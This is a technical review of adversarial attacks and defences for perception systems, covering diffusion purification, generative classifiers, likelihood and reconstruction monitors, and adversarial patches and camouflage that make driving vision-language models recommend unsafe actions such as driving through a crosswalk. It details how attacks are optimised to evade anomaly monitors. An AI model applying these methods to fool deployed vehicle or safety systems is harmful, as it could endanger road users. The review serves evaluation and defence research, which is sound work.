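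On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the best adversarially trained model had a robust accuracy of 65.2%. DiffPure's claimed accuracy was higher, at 70.6%, but its re-measured accuracy was 46.8%, 18 points below the adversarially trained model. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the two approaches are about equal, at 78.3% for adversarial training and 79.5% for DiffPure. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, Nie and colleagues claimed 40.9% for DiffPure and 37.9% for adversarial training. An overestimate much smaller than the one on CIFAR-10 would reverse that order.

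The better argument for purification is that it can defend against attacks it wasn't designed for. A classifier trained against L-infinity attacks kept 49.0% accuracy against them, but only 4.8% against StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. DiffPure kept 70.0% and 55.0%, respectively. DiffPure's scores were measured with the same adjoint gradients that inflated its main result, so its real accuracy is probably lower, but its accuracy against StAdv would have to be about 50 points lower to match the classifier's.

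Engineers can also combine purification with adversarial training. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier did better than either alone, but that test also used the weaker attack. PixelDefend had also appeared to gain from this combination, but the gain disappeared under a stronger attack.

### Time and clean accuracy

PixelDefend processed 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on a 2017 graphics card. DiffPure took 10.6 seconds to clean and classify one CIFAR-10 image on a V100 data-centre processor, 190 times as long as classifying it without cleaning. An ImageNet photograph took 17.1 seconds with 150 noise steps, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 240 metres in that time. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is unsuitable for real-time tasks.

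Purification would run faster on newer hardware or with a shorter reverse process. In *ADBM*'s tests, cutting DiffPure's denoising from 100 steps to 10 lowered clean accuracy from 90.5% to 84.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 41.0%. With the sampler that adds no fresh noise, 10 steps gave the same robust accuracy and a clean accuracy of 92.2%. Much of the computation therefore seems avoidable, though even 10 runs of a large network on every camera frame may be too slow for a vehicle.

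Cleaning also causes errors on images that haven't been attacked. PixelDefend lowered one classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 92% to 85%. Nearly all the images a perception system processes are ordinary, so this loss could cause more errors than the defence prevents. Song and colleagues tried to reduce the loss by cleaning only images with a low likelihood under the generative model, but they chose the threshold using knowledge of the possible attacks.

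### Small objects

The results for faces suggest that cleaning damages subtle features first. When Nie and colleagues raised the noise from 40% to 50% of the full process, accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.1 percentage points for eyeglasses but by 2.2 for smiles, which are harder to recognise. Cleaning is likely to affect distant pedestrians and small lesions more as it does smiles than as it does eyeglasses.

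If the noise hides an object, the diffusion model has to fill the gap with something plausible. On a road, that will usually be more road, because most patches of road contain no pedestrian. In a scan, it will usually be healthy tissue if the training images came mostly from healthy people. The model could also add an object where a noisy patch resembles one. Han and colleagues saw a diffusion model produce false brain tissue from perturbed MRI measurements, though they used a different procedure.

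CIFAR-10 accuracy doesn't measure how often cleaning removes small details, because each image has one label and its object usually fills much of the frame. Cleaning could remove a cyclist from a street scene and still count as a success if the label is "street". Robust accuracy is therefore also a poor measure of attacks on the cleaning step itself. Nie and colleagues optimised perturbations to make DiffPure's output differ as much as possible from its input, and the classifier still labelled 85% of the images correctly. They judged this attack less effective than one on the whole system, which left 76% correctly labelled. But they judged success by the class label, so an attack that removed small details from every image would have looked like a failure.

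## Generative models used to classify or to flag unusual inputs

Besides purifying images before they reach a classifier, a generative model can replace the classifier or flag unusual inputs. Both of these uses assume that the model will give a low probability to inputs unlike its training examples. An ordinary classifier lacks this safeguard because it has to choose one of its labels even for an image of static. The approach works fairly well for handwritten digits but much less well for photographs.

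### Labels and alarms from likelihoods

A generative classifier learns $p(x\mid y)$, the distribution of images within each class, and $p(y)$, how common each class is. The joint probability of an image and a label can be written as $p(y\mid x)\,p(x)$ or as $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$. Setting the two equal and dividing by $p(x)$ gives Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}$$

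The classifier chooses the label with the largest numerator in Bayes' rule. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and an image has a log-likelihood of −2,000 as a cat and −2,003 as a dog. The likelihoods differ by a factor of $e^3$, about 20, so the classifier assigns "cat" a probability of 95%. But it also assigns "cat" 95% for an image of static with log-likelihoods of −9,000 and −9,003, because dividing by the sum of the numerators removes the evidence that neither class fits.

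A low-likelihood monitor uses that evidence. In the version by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, the system rejects an input if

$$-\log p(x)>\bar d+\alpha s$$

where $\bar d$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $-\log p(x)$ over the training data, and $\alpha$ sets how strict the monitor is.

A reconstruction-error monitor passes the input through an autoencoder and raises an alarm if $\|x-\hat x\|_2^2$ exceeds a threshold. An autoencoder trained on undamaged parts should reproduce them well and reproduce a scratch badly. The monitor fails if the autoencoder is good enough to reproduce the scratch too. It can also fail because averaging the error over the whole image hides a small scratch, as it hid the erased pedestrian in the first section. Scoring small patches separately would make the scratch stand out.

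### Analysis by synthesis

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained a separate VAE for each of the ten digits and used these models to classify images, a method called analysis by synthesis.

1. For each digit, try 8,000 random codes in that digit's VAE and keep the one that explains the image best.
2. Improve this code with 50 gradient steps.
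3. Compute a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which is high if a plausible code decodes to something close to the image.
4. Choose the digit with the highest bound.

The search replaces the encoder, which an attacker could fool. Adding a small constant to every class's score makes the probabilities more even when no digit fits, so the model no longer gives random noise a confident label.

The table gives accuracy on MNIST after the most effective attack on each image. The L0 budget is the number of pixels the attacker may change. A second version of the method first turns every pixel black or white.

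| Model | No attack | L2, 1.5 | L-infinity, 0.3 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, black and white | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The first version scores 80% under the L2 budget and 8% under the per-pixel budget, partly because the per-pixel budget allows much larger changes. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 length of 8.4, more than five times the L2 budget. The adversarially trained network was trained for a per-pixel limit of exactly 0.3, and Schott and colleagues report that the black-and-white version would be well ahead of it at 0.35.

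Some of the attacks were adaptive. The search blocks ordinary gradients, so the researchers estimated them numerically. They also designed an attack that moves the image towards what a wrong digit's VAE would generate, which left 85% of images correctly classified within the L2 budget. The boundary attack, which uses only the model's final label, was slightly stronger and left 83%, so an attack designed for a model is not always the strongest one against it.

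Schott and colleagues also derived a guaranteed L2 margin for each image, which averaged 0.69. The guarantee assumes that the search finds the best possible code. Many of the smallest successful perturbations also made the digit ambiguous to a person, as expected of a robust classifier. But a preliminary version for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of unattacked images correctly.

Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, used a similar search with a single generator that takes the class as an input. They describe their model as extremely robust to black-box attacks, but they claim only that it is more robust than ordinary classifiers to white-box attacks.

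### A generative classifier re-tested

Li and colleagues used an encoder to avoid the slow search. Their classifiers were also based on VAEs, and they tested several ways of connecting the image, the code and the label. Under PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST, the best design kept 29.7% accuracy and the other generative designs kept 2% to 7%. On a two-class set of aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, the best kept 84% accuracy with a budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps.

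Two fully generative designs scored below 50% on all ten CIFAR-10 classes even without an attack, so Li and colleagues built another version on features from VGG16, an ordinary discriminative network.

In the main experiments, the attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know about the monitors. When Li and colleagues attacked both together, the detection rate fell but the classifier became more accurate, which they took as a sign that the attack could not defeat both at once. However, a version of PGD with momentum reduced the best MNIST design's accuracy to 5.0%, so the tests with ordinary PGD had greatly overstated the design's robustness.

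A later adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST (perturbation budget 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (8/255). The classifier's score for each class is a sum of four terms, including the reconstruction error and the error in predicting the label from the code. Only the label-prediction error differed much between classes, so the attack targeted that term alone. How well each class explained the image therefore had little influence on the label, although it was meant to make the classifier robust.

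Tramèr and colleagues also defeated a monitor that compares the classifier's output probabilities with those usual for the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, they altered each image until its VGG16 features matched those of a real image from another class. This fooled both the classifier and the monitor every time. On MNIST, the adversarial examples succeeded about 90% of the time, but the classifier's randomness made it mislabel even unaltered digits in 5% to 10% of attempts. They leave open whether such attacks would work on analysis by synthesis.

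### The label is a small part of the likelihood

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) found a more general reason for these failures. It used a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns images into Gaussian noise and gives an exact likelihood. Under its CIFAR-10 model, an image takes about 3.5 bits per pixel value, or roughly 10,800 bits in total, while a label chosen from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits. Learning the classes therefore improves the likelihood very little, and the model trained for likelihood alone reached only 56.8% accuracy. Adding a separate classification loss raised this to 83.2%.

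The same imbalance weakens a monitor that flags improbable inputs. If an image is 20 bits more probable under one class than under any other, the classifier is more than 99.999% confident in that class. But the probabilities of ordinary photographs differ by far more than 20 bits, so an image paired with the wrong label still has a probability in the normal range.

Fetaya and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed the label and evaded the monitor. To meet both conditions, they added a penalty for unlikely images to the Carlini–Wagner attack. They also adapted the boundary attack, which starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the original while keeping the label wrong and, in their version, evading the monitor. On CIFAR-10, they limited the change to an L2 length of 33/255, only about 0.6 brightness steps per colour value if spread evenly.

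| Dataset | L2 budget | Carlini–Wagner, adapted | Boundary attack, not adapted | Boundary attack, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 14–17% | 36–43% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33/255 | 3–6% | 67–72% | 100% |

Testing only the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 would have made the monitor look nearly perfect. The 0% on MNIST is also misleading, because the boundary attack evaded the monitor far more often when it was not set up to do so.

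Fetaya and colleagues cross-faded 1,179 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes. Every blend passed the monitor, even though the threshold was strict enough to reject 21% of genuine test images. With MNIST, all the blends passed for only 0.5% of pairs. The researchers then replaced the black backgrounds of the digits with CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifier still got 98% of the digits right, but the model now assigned blends a higher probability than real images. The monitor therefore seems to fail when much of the image is unrelated to the label, as in most street scenes.

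They also proved that fitting the data closely does not guarantee that a model will detect adversarial examples. In their example, most points of class A lie in a thin shell around a ball and a few lie inside it. Class B has even fewer points in the ball, and its other points are far away. The model is exact for B but spreads A evenly over the ball and the shell. With 3,072 dimensions and a shell 1% as thick as the ball's radius, the ball holds only about 5 parts in 100 trillion of that volume. The model therefore gives A almost no probability there and labels everything in the ball B. An attacker can move an A point from the shell into the ball with a tiny change, which raises its likelihood under the model. With enough dimensions, the KL divergence between model and data can be arbitrarily small. The proof does not show that real image models fail in this way.

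### Diffusion classifiers

A diffusion model can classify images if its noise-predicting network accepts a label as an extra input. The system adds noise to the image, asks the network to estimate the noise under each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest error. This approximates Bayes' rule, because the average error gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\log p(x\mid y)\ \ge\ -\mathbb{E}_{\eta,t}\left[w_t\,\|\eta_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\eta\|_2^2\right]+C$$

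Here $w_t$ is a weight for each noise level and $C$ is a small constant. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) describes how to do this with an existing model, without further training, but does not study adversarial attacks.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested attacks in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*. They also added a purification step called likelihood maximisation. Before classifying an image, this step changes each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps to make the image more probable. The table gives accuracies on 512 CIFAR-10 images. JEM was the most robust of three older generative classifiers they tested; the other two scored 0% under every attack.

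| Method | No attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 0.05% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| Diffusion classifier with likelihood maximisation | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |
| Network adversarially trained for L-infinity | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |

The diffusion classifier alone is about half as robust to L-infinity attacks as the adversarially trained network. Most of the improvement comes from the cleaning step, since that step gave 71.7% even when placed before an ordinary classifier.

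The attacks on the full method were adaptive, but they may not have been strong enough. Most of them left the cleaning step out of the gradient computation, the kind of approximation that had overstated the robustness of other purifiers. Chen and colleagues checked this with exact gradients and found almost no difference (69.5% against 69.9%), but memory limits restricted the check to a version with one cleaning step instead of five. They also used AutoAttack on their own method but PGD with averaged gradients on DiffPure, which they justify by showing that their method's gradients vary little between runs.

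The StAdv column needs checking too, because the diffusion classifier's accuracy is the same with and without the attack. The classifier may be very robust to shifted pixels, or the attack may have failed. The 4.8-point lead over adversarial training is close to the margin of error for 512 images.

Chen and colleagues argue that the classifier would be fully robust if its diffusion model were perfect, which they define as fitting both the training and the test images. They report 100% robust accuracy for such a model. It compares an attacked image with a memorised set that contains the original, so the result is little evidence of how robust the classifier would be on new images.

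The basic method is also slow. With ten classes and 1,000 noise levels, it needs 10,000 network evaluations per image. Chen and colleagues modified the network to handle all classes at once, which would cut this to 1,000. Using fewer noise levels barely affected accuracy on clean images but made the classifier much less robust.

Other researchers combine generative models with adversarial training, or use them only to train ordinary classifiers. In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) adversarially trained a generative classifier that matched an ordinary one against perturbations up to the size used in training and did much better against larger ones. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports that small classifiers and object detectors built on a frozen diffusion model's features gain some robustness with little computation, but remain less robust than the best adversarially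 trained networks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion models to improve adversarial training, so they add no computation when the classifier runs.

### House numbers and the CIFAR-10 model

A monitor has to flag unusual inputs even when nobody is attacking. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood the model assigned to SVHN's images of house numbers, which it had never seen.

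| Images | Bits per pixel value |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.39 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.46 |
| SVHN, test images | 2.39 |
| Images of one uniform colour | 0.59 |

Under a model trained on CIFAR-10, the average house-number image from SVHN takes about 3,300 fewer bits to encode than the average CIFAR-10 test image, with 3,072 values in each image. A monitor that flags low-likelihood images would therefore let nearly all the house numbers through. VAEs and PixelCNN also gave the house numbers higher likelihoods, and a Glow model trained on clothing did the same for handwritten digits. Averaging the likelihoods of five models did not help. However, a model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than SVHN images.

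Glow's likelihood combines how probable the image's code is with how much the network stretches space around the image. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version in which the stretching was the same for every image, and house numbers still scored higher than the photographs it was trained on. The stretching had seemed to be responsible for those higher scores, but it can't be the only cause.

### A Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions

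A simple Gaussian model reproduces the effect. Suppose that each of an image's 3,072 values, measured from the average image, is independent and follows a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood is then

$$\log p(x)=\text{constant}-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|_2^2$$

so the most probable image is the one with every value at zero, a featureless average. But the model almost never produces anything like it. The squared length of a sample is a sum of 3,072 squares, each with an average of 1, so it is nearly always close to 3,072. Half of it has a standard deviation of 39.

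Samples rarely fall near the most probable point because the region around it has so little volume. Nearly all samples fall in a region called the typical set, which in many dimensions can be far from the point of highest density. A typicality test flags an input whose log-likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. In the table, both limits are three standard deviations, or about 118, from the mean.

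| Input | Squared length | Log-likelihood compared with an average sample | Low-likelihood monitor | Typicality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sample | 3,072 | 0 | Passes | Passes |
| Less varied image (82% of the variance) | 2,519 | +276 | Passes | Alarm |
| Every value zero | 0 | +1,536 | Passes | Alarm |
| More varied image (120% of the variance) | 3,686 | −307 | Alarm | Alarm |
| One value of 55.4, the rest zero | 3,069 | +1 | Passes | Passes |

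The figure of 82% is roughly the ratio of SVHN's pixel variance to CIFAR-10's. The two datasets also have similar average images, so Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They derived an approximation that applies beyond this simple model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

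The left side is the average log-likelihood of the unfamiliar data $q$ minus that of the training data $p^*$. On the right, $x_0$ is their shared average, $\nabla^2\log p$ is the curvature of the log-likelihood, and $\Sigma$ describes how much each dataset varies. In the Gaussian example the curvature is −1 in every direction, which gives $\tfrac12\times 3{,}072\times 0.18=276$, as in the table. For the version of Glow with constant stretching, the difference is positive for almost any weights, so more training would not have removed the effect. The approximation is crude far from the average image, but it correctly predicted that moving pixel values towards mid-grey would raise the likelihood.

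This is a serious weakness for a vehicle's anomaly monitor. Thick fog and a dirty lens both reduce contrast, so the monitor might assign a higher likelihood to frames that give the detector less visual information.

### Attacks that keep the score normal

Someone who knows the monitor can include its score $s(x')$ and threshold $\tau$ in the attack:

$$\min_{x'}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(x')+\lambda\max\left(0,\ s(x')-\tau\right)$$

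The first term is small when the classifier or detector gives the wrong output the attacker wants. The second is zero whenever the monitor does not flag the image, so the attacker only has to make the image look ordinary enough to meet the threshold. The score $s$ is $-\log p(x')$ for a monitor that flags low-likelihood inputs and the reconstruction error for a reconstruction monitor. Fetaya and colleagues used the likelihood score to adapt the Carlini–Wagner attack. Their results with the boundary attack showed that an attacker may not need gradients.

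The recent evidence on reconstruction error comes from detectors of AI-generated images. Unlike an inspection monitor, these detectors treat a low error as the warning sign, because it suggests that a generative model made the image. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) computed gradients through the reconstruction and the detector together, with full access to both, and found such detectors highly vulnerable. Demchenko and colleagues note that when the detector has no separate classifier, the autoencoder is effectively the classifier. An attacker who generated the image already has that autoencoder, so keeping the detector's code secret gives little protection.

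For a safety monitor, it matters whether an attack raises or lowers the reconstruction error. Demchenko and colleagues raised it, which in a vehicle or on an inspection line would cause a false alarm. To hide a hazard, an attacker has to lower the error while leaving the hazard in place. That may be harder, because the autoencoder has to reproduce an object it was not trained on, without any retraining. Success at raising the error does not establish success at lowering it, or the reverse.

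### Proposed repairs

The simplest repair is a typicality test, which adds a second threshold to catch suspiciously probable inputs. Li and colleagues suggested this but left it to future work. The test would catch a uniformly grey frame, but the last row of the table above shows that an input can have a normal score and still be nothing like the training data. It would probably not stop the boundary attack on CIFAR-10 either, because that attack changes each value in an image by less than one brightness step on average, and the blends it passes through were only slightly more probable than real photographs.

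A likelihood ratio compares two models:

$$\log p_{\text{data}}(x)-\log p_{\text{background}}(x)$$

The background model learns general properties of images, such as smoothness. If a blank wall gains 5,000 bits under both models because it is smooth, the gain cancels, and the score depends more on whether the content resembles the training data. This addresses the SVHN problem directly, but an informed attacker can still compute gradients through both models and optimise the difference.

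Nalisnick and colleagues cite two other fixes. Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang trained several generative models and combined their likelihoods into a score for detecting unusual data. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues trained the model with examples of outliers, which reduced the CIFAR-10 and SVHN problem. Outlier training is practical for an inspection line with a known list of defects, but harder to use on roads, where nobody can list everything that might appear.

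Feature-space scores measure how far an input's features in a trained network are from the usual ones, rather than comparing raw pixels. Li and colleagues found that one of their likelihood monitors worked much better on VGG16 features than on pixels against attacks not designed to evade it. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues shows the weakness of this approach. If an altered image has the same features as a real image of another class, every score computed from those features is also the same. Their experiment used a monitor on the classifier's output probabilities, but the argument applies to any monitor that uses the classifier's features.

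These studies tested only one of these repairs, feature-based monitoring, against an attacker who knew the system, and the monitoring failed. They tested the others on unfamiliar datasets, whose images nobody had optimised to pass the monitor.

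## Vision-language models that read driving scenes

In the example pipeline, a vision-language model (VLM) describes the road and chooses the next manoeuvre. Like some of the monitors in the previous section, it works from image features, so an attacker who alters one image to match the features of another can change what the model writes about it. Researchers have attacked several driving VLMs since late 2024, and most of the attacks changed the models' answers. Few of the tests let the model steer, so it is less clear how often those answers would cause an accident.

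### How an image becomes a sentence

A typical VLM has three parts.

1. The image encoder cuts the picture into small square tiles and computes a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each tile.
2. The projector converts these embeddings into the form in which the language model receives words.
3. The language model takes the converted tiles together with the user's question and generates an answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word.

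*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes nearly the same arrangement in models that control robots, which output movements instead of sentences.

Many VLMs take their image encoder from CLIP, a public model trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Dolphins, a driving VLM that appears in most of the studies below, gives its CLIP encoder images of 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder splits each image into tiles 14 pixels wide, so 576 tiles cover the whole road scene.

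For an image $x$ and a question $q$, the probability of an answer with the tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$ is

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n\mid x,q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(w_t\mid x,q,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Each token a vision-language model writes depends on the image, the question and every earlier token. Suppose a model has written "The road ahead is" and gives "blocked" a raw score one point higher than "clear". If these are the only candidates, "blocked" has a probability of 73%. A perturbation that raises the score of "clear" by 1.5 points cuts this to 38%, so a model that always picks the more likely word now writes "clear". Because later tokens depend on this word, the attacker can also change the model's recommendation, for example by raising the probability that it recommends driving on from 3% to 95%.

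If the model names the manoeuvre before explaining it, a wrong manoeuvre also makes a false explanation more likely. An answer such as "accelerate, because the road is clear" therefore doesn't prove that the encoder missed the pedestrian.

### Where a perturbation acts

An attacker with access to the encoder $f$ can ignore the language model and make the altered image's embedding resemble that of a target:

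$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \cos\left(f(x+\delta),\,f(x_{\text{target}})\right)$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. This attack is the VLM counterpart of Kos and colleagues' latent attack on autoencoders. If the encoder's output for the altered image matched the target's exactly, the language model would answer every question as if it had received the target. An untargeted version moves the embedding away from the original image's embedding.

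An attacker with access to the weights can compute gradients through the whole model and use them to perturb the image so that one chosen sentence becomes more likely. But that sentence answers a particular question, so the perturbation may fail when the user asks something else. An attacker without access to the weights can submit slightly different images and keep the changes that bring the answer closer to the chosen sentence.

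### Camouflage on a car

Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, optimised a pattern that covers the surface of another vehicle. They trained it on 6,000 images from CARLA, a driving simulator that renders programmed scenes rather than generating video with a world model. The training pushed the outputs of the encoder and the projector away from their normal values, without using any question put to the model. Like the stickers on road signs, the pattern changes the image more than any small perturbation budget allows.

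The table gives the success rates for questions about what the vehicle should do (planning), what will happen next (prediction) and what is in the scene (perception). RAUCA is an earlier camouflage attack on vehicle detectors.

| Attack | Planning | Prediction | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bounded change to the whole image (PGD) | 4% | 2% | 8% |
| RAUCA | 14% | 40% | 18% |
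| New camouflage | 78% | 56% | 28% |

The new pattern changed the recommended action far more often than it changed the description of the scene, so a monitor that checks only the description could miss most of these failures. But the paper's main text does not define success for the three categories, so differences in definition may explain part of the gap.

Kong and colleagues mention various driving models in their abstract but name only Dolphins in their experiments. They conclude that the attack still works mainly with white-box access. The attack succeeded less often at smaller camera pitches, among the 22.5, 45 and 67.5 degrees they tested. A windscreen camera views the car ahead at a pitch close to zero, so the reported success rates may overstate the risk on the road.

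The random pattern results also show that changes in wording can overstate an attack's effect. The average of three standard measures of word overlap fell from 1 to 0.60 when the car had a random pattern, although the success rate was 0%. With the optimised camouflage, the average was 0.41. Much of the drop in overlap therefore came from harmless rewording.

### Patches that work on several models

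An attacker usually won't know which VLM a vehicle uses. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested whether a patterned patch optimised for one model also works on others. They compared three camera-only driving VLMs, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, which have different image encoders and combine images with text in different ways.

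The researchers put the patches on advertising panels in CARLA. In one scenario, a car travelling at 30 km/h approaches a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and the patch is meant to make the VLM recommend driving on. In the other, a car travels at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and the patch is meant to make the VLM recommend turning right, into the barrier. The researchers optimised the patches with a black-box method that used only the models' answers.

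The patch on the bus shelter at the crosswalk takes up 5% to 7% of the image's width when the car is 10 metres away from the crosswalk. Shrinking the frame to the size that Dolphins' encoder accepts would leave the patch 17 to 24 pixels wide, or less than two tiles. The patch doesn't cover the pedestrian, so the attack depends on how the model combines distant parts of the image.

The table gives the percentage of frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action, first for the crosswalk and then for the highway.

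| Patch optimised for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 / 78.3 | 58.3 / 61.7 | 62.1 / 65.4 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 / 64.2 | 84.4 / 85.7 | 68.5 / 70.8 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 / 68.1 | 72.1 / 74.3 | 71.7 / 73.9 |

Even the weakest transfer caused unsafe recommendations in 58% of frames. A single patch optimised for all three models caused them in 64% to 70%. Combining the predictions of several VLMs lowered attack success rates by 8 to 15 percentage points, a small gain for the computation needed to run several large models.

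The paper's more detailed conclusions are less reliable. It defines the transfer rate as a patch's success rate on the new model divided by its success rate on the model it was made for. For the patch made for LeapVAD and tested on OmniDrive at the crosswalk, that is 72.1 divided by 71.7, or 1.01. The paper gives 0.85, apparently because it divided by the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch. The highway figure has the same error.

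With the correct values, OmniDrive replaces Dolphins as the model most vulnerable to transferred patches. In the raw rates, patches also transfer better between LeapVAD and OmniDrive than between LeapVAD and Dolphins, in both directions and both scenarios. This contradicts Fernandez and colleagues, who argue that Dolphins and LeapVAD share weaknesses because both have CLIP-based encoders, while OmniDrive's different encoder partly isolates it.

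In a companion paper, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) attacked the same three models in the same two scenarios. They report 71.8% for OmniDrive at the crosswalk, compared with 84.4% in the transfer study, so differences of a few points between models mean little. The effect of the patch is much larger than this variation. The models recommended an unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with a patch and in 3.8% to 6.3% without one.

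Both papers used a scene without a patch as the baseline. An ordinary colourful advertisement would have been a better control, because it would have separated the effect of the optimised pattern from the effect of any bright object beside the road.

### Errors that last over several frames

A vehicle can ignore a single wrong answer if the answers before and after it are right. In the companion study, however, the wrong recommendations lasted for 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average. The frames were half a second apart, so an average run of errors lasted about three to four seconds. A car at 30 km/h travels roughly 25 to 33 metres in that time, about the distance from which the patch at the bus shelter first becomes visible. A majority vote over the last few answers would not help during such a run.

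Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, attacked recorded video instead, using 800 videos from BDD100K and 85 scenes from nuScenes, two collections of real road footage. One stage of the attack perturbs objects in selected frames so that they no longer match the video's captions. The next stage targets moving objects and makes the features of neighbouring frames less similar, which should make it harder for a model to follow what is happening. They computed the perturbations on public models and tested them on three VLMs.

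| Model | BDD100K, first stage | BDD100K, both stages | nuScenes, first stage | nuScenes, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71% | 57.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

Bin Jahlan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the disruption of motion. But the later stage also adds another perturbation and uses a different public model, and either change could have strengthened the attack. The later stage also made the altered BDD100K videos look less like the originals, with structural similarity falling from 0.93 to 0.82. It made no difference to the attack's success on BDD100K against Dolphins, the only one of the three models designed for driving.

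An attack counted as successful if the word overlap between the descriptions before and after it was below 0.5. Word overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts together. "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead" and "Someone on foot is walking across the street" share only two of 13 words, so this harmless paraphrase would count as a successful attack. But "The car should stop because the light is red" and the same sentence with "green" share seven of nine words, so this dangerous change would count as a failed attack.

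Some of the changed descriptions matter. In one example, Dolphins' output described the car driving forward and then stopping, but after the attack it described only the car driving forward. The success rates don't show how common such omissions are. The researchers compared their method with two other attacks but not with random noise, which would have shown how often the wording changes without a deliberate attack. The GRILL tests on Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 also measured only how much the descriptions changed.

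### From a wrong recommendation to a wrong manoeuvre

In an open-loop test, the model answers questions about a fixed series of frames, so its answers don't affect later frames. In a closed-loop test, its output moves the vehicle, which changes the next frame. An error can lead to worse errors, or the vehicle can recover.

The two patch papers describe their experiments as closed-loop, but they mainly measure success by the share of frames in which the model recommends an unsafe action. The transfer study also ran each model on recorded approaches. In that respect they are open-loop, like the camouflage and video studies.

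A success rate per frame does not translate directly into a collision rate. Suppose a car approaches the crosswalk at 30 km/h, and the model recommends braking in three of ten frames taken half a second apart. If each correct answer triggers half a second of braking at 7 metres per second squared, and the car otherwise keeps its speed, three correct answers are enough to stop it. Whether it stops in time depends on when those answers come and whether the car accelerates in between.

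Two earlier attacks targeted LMDrive, a VLM that controls a car in CARLA, in closed-loop tests. The attack in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) used white-box access to reduce the infraction score, a multiplier that shrinks with each offence, by 23.88%. The car collided more often with vehicles and roadside structures, and in one run it veered into a petrol station. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lowered the overall driving score by 18.87% on average without access to the model, compared with 6.78% for other methods. It also reports that route completion fell by 61.11% in a test on physical vehicles.

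These closed-loop results show that changed answers can change how a vehicle drives. The drops in driving score aren't comparable with the much larger success rates of over 70% in the patch studies, because a driving score covers a whole route and a success rate covers only the frames near the patch. The attacks also differ, since Kong and colleagues describe both LMDrive attacks as largely digital, meaning that they altered the camera's frames, whereas the patches and the camouflage were objects in the simulated scene.

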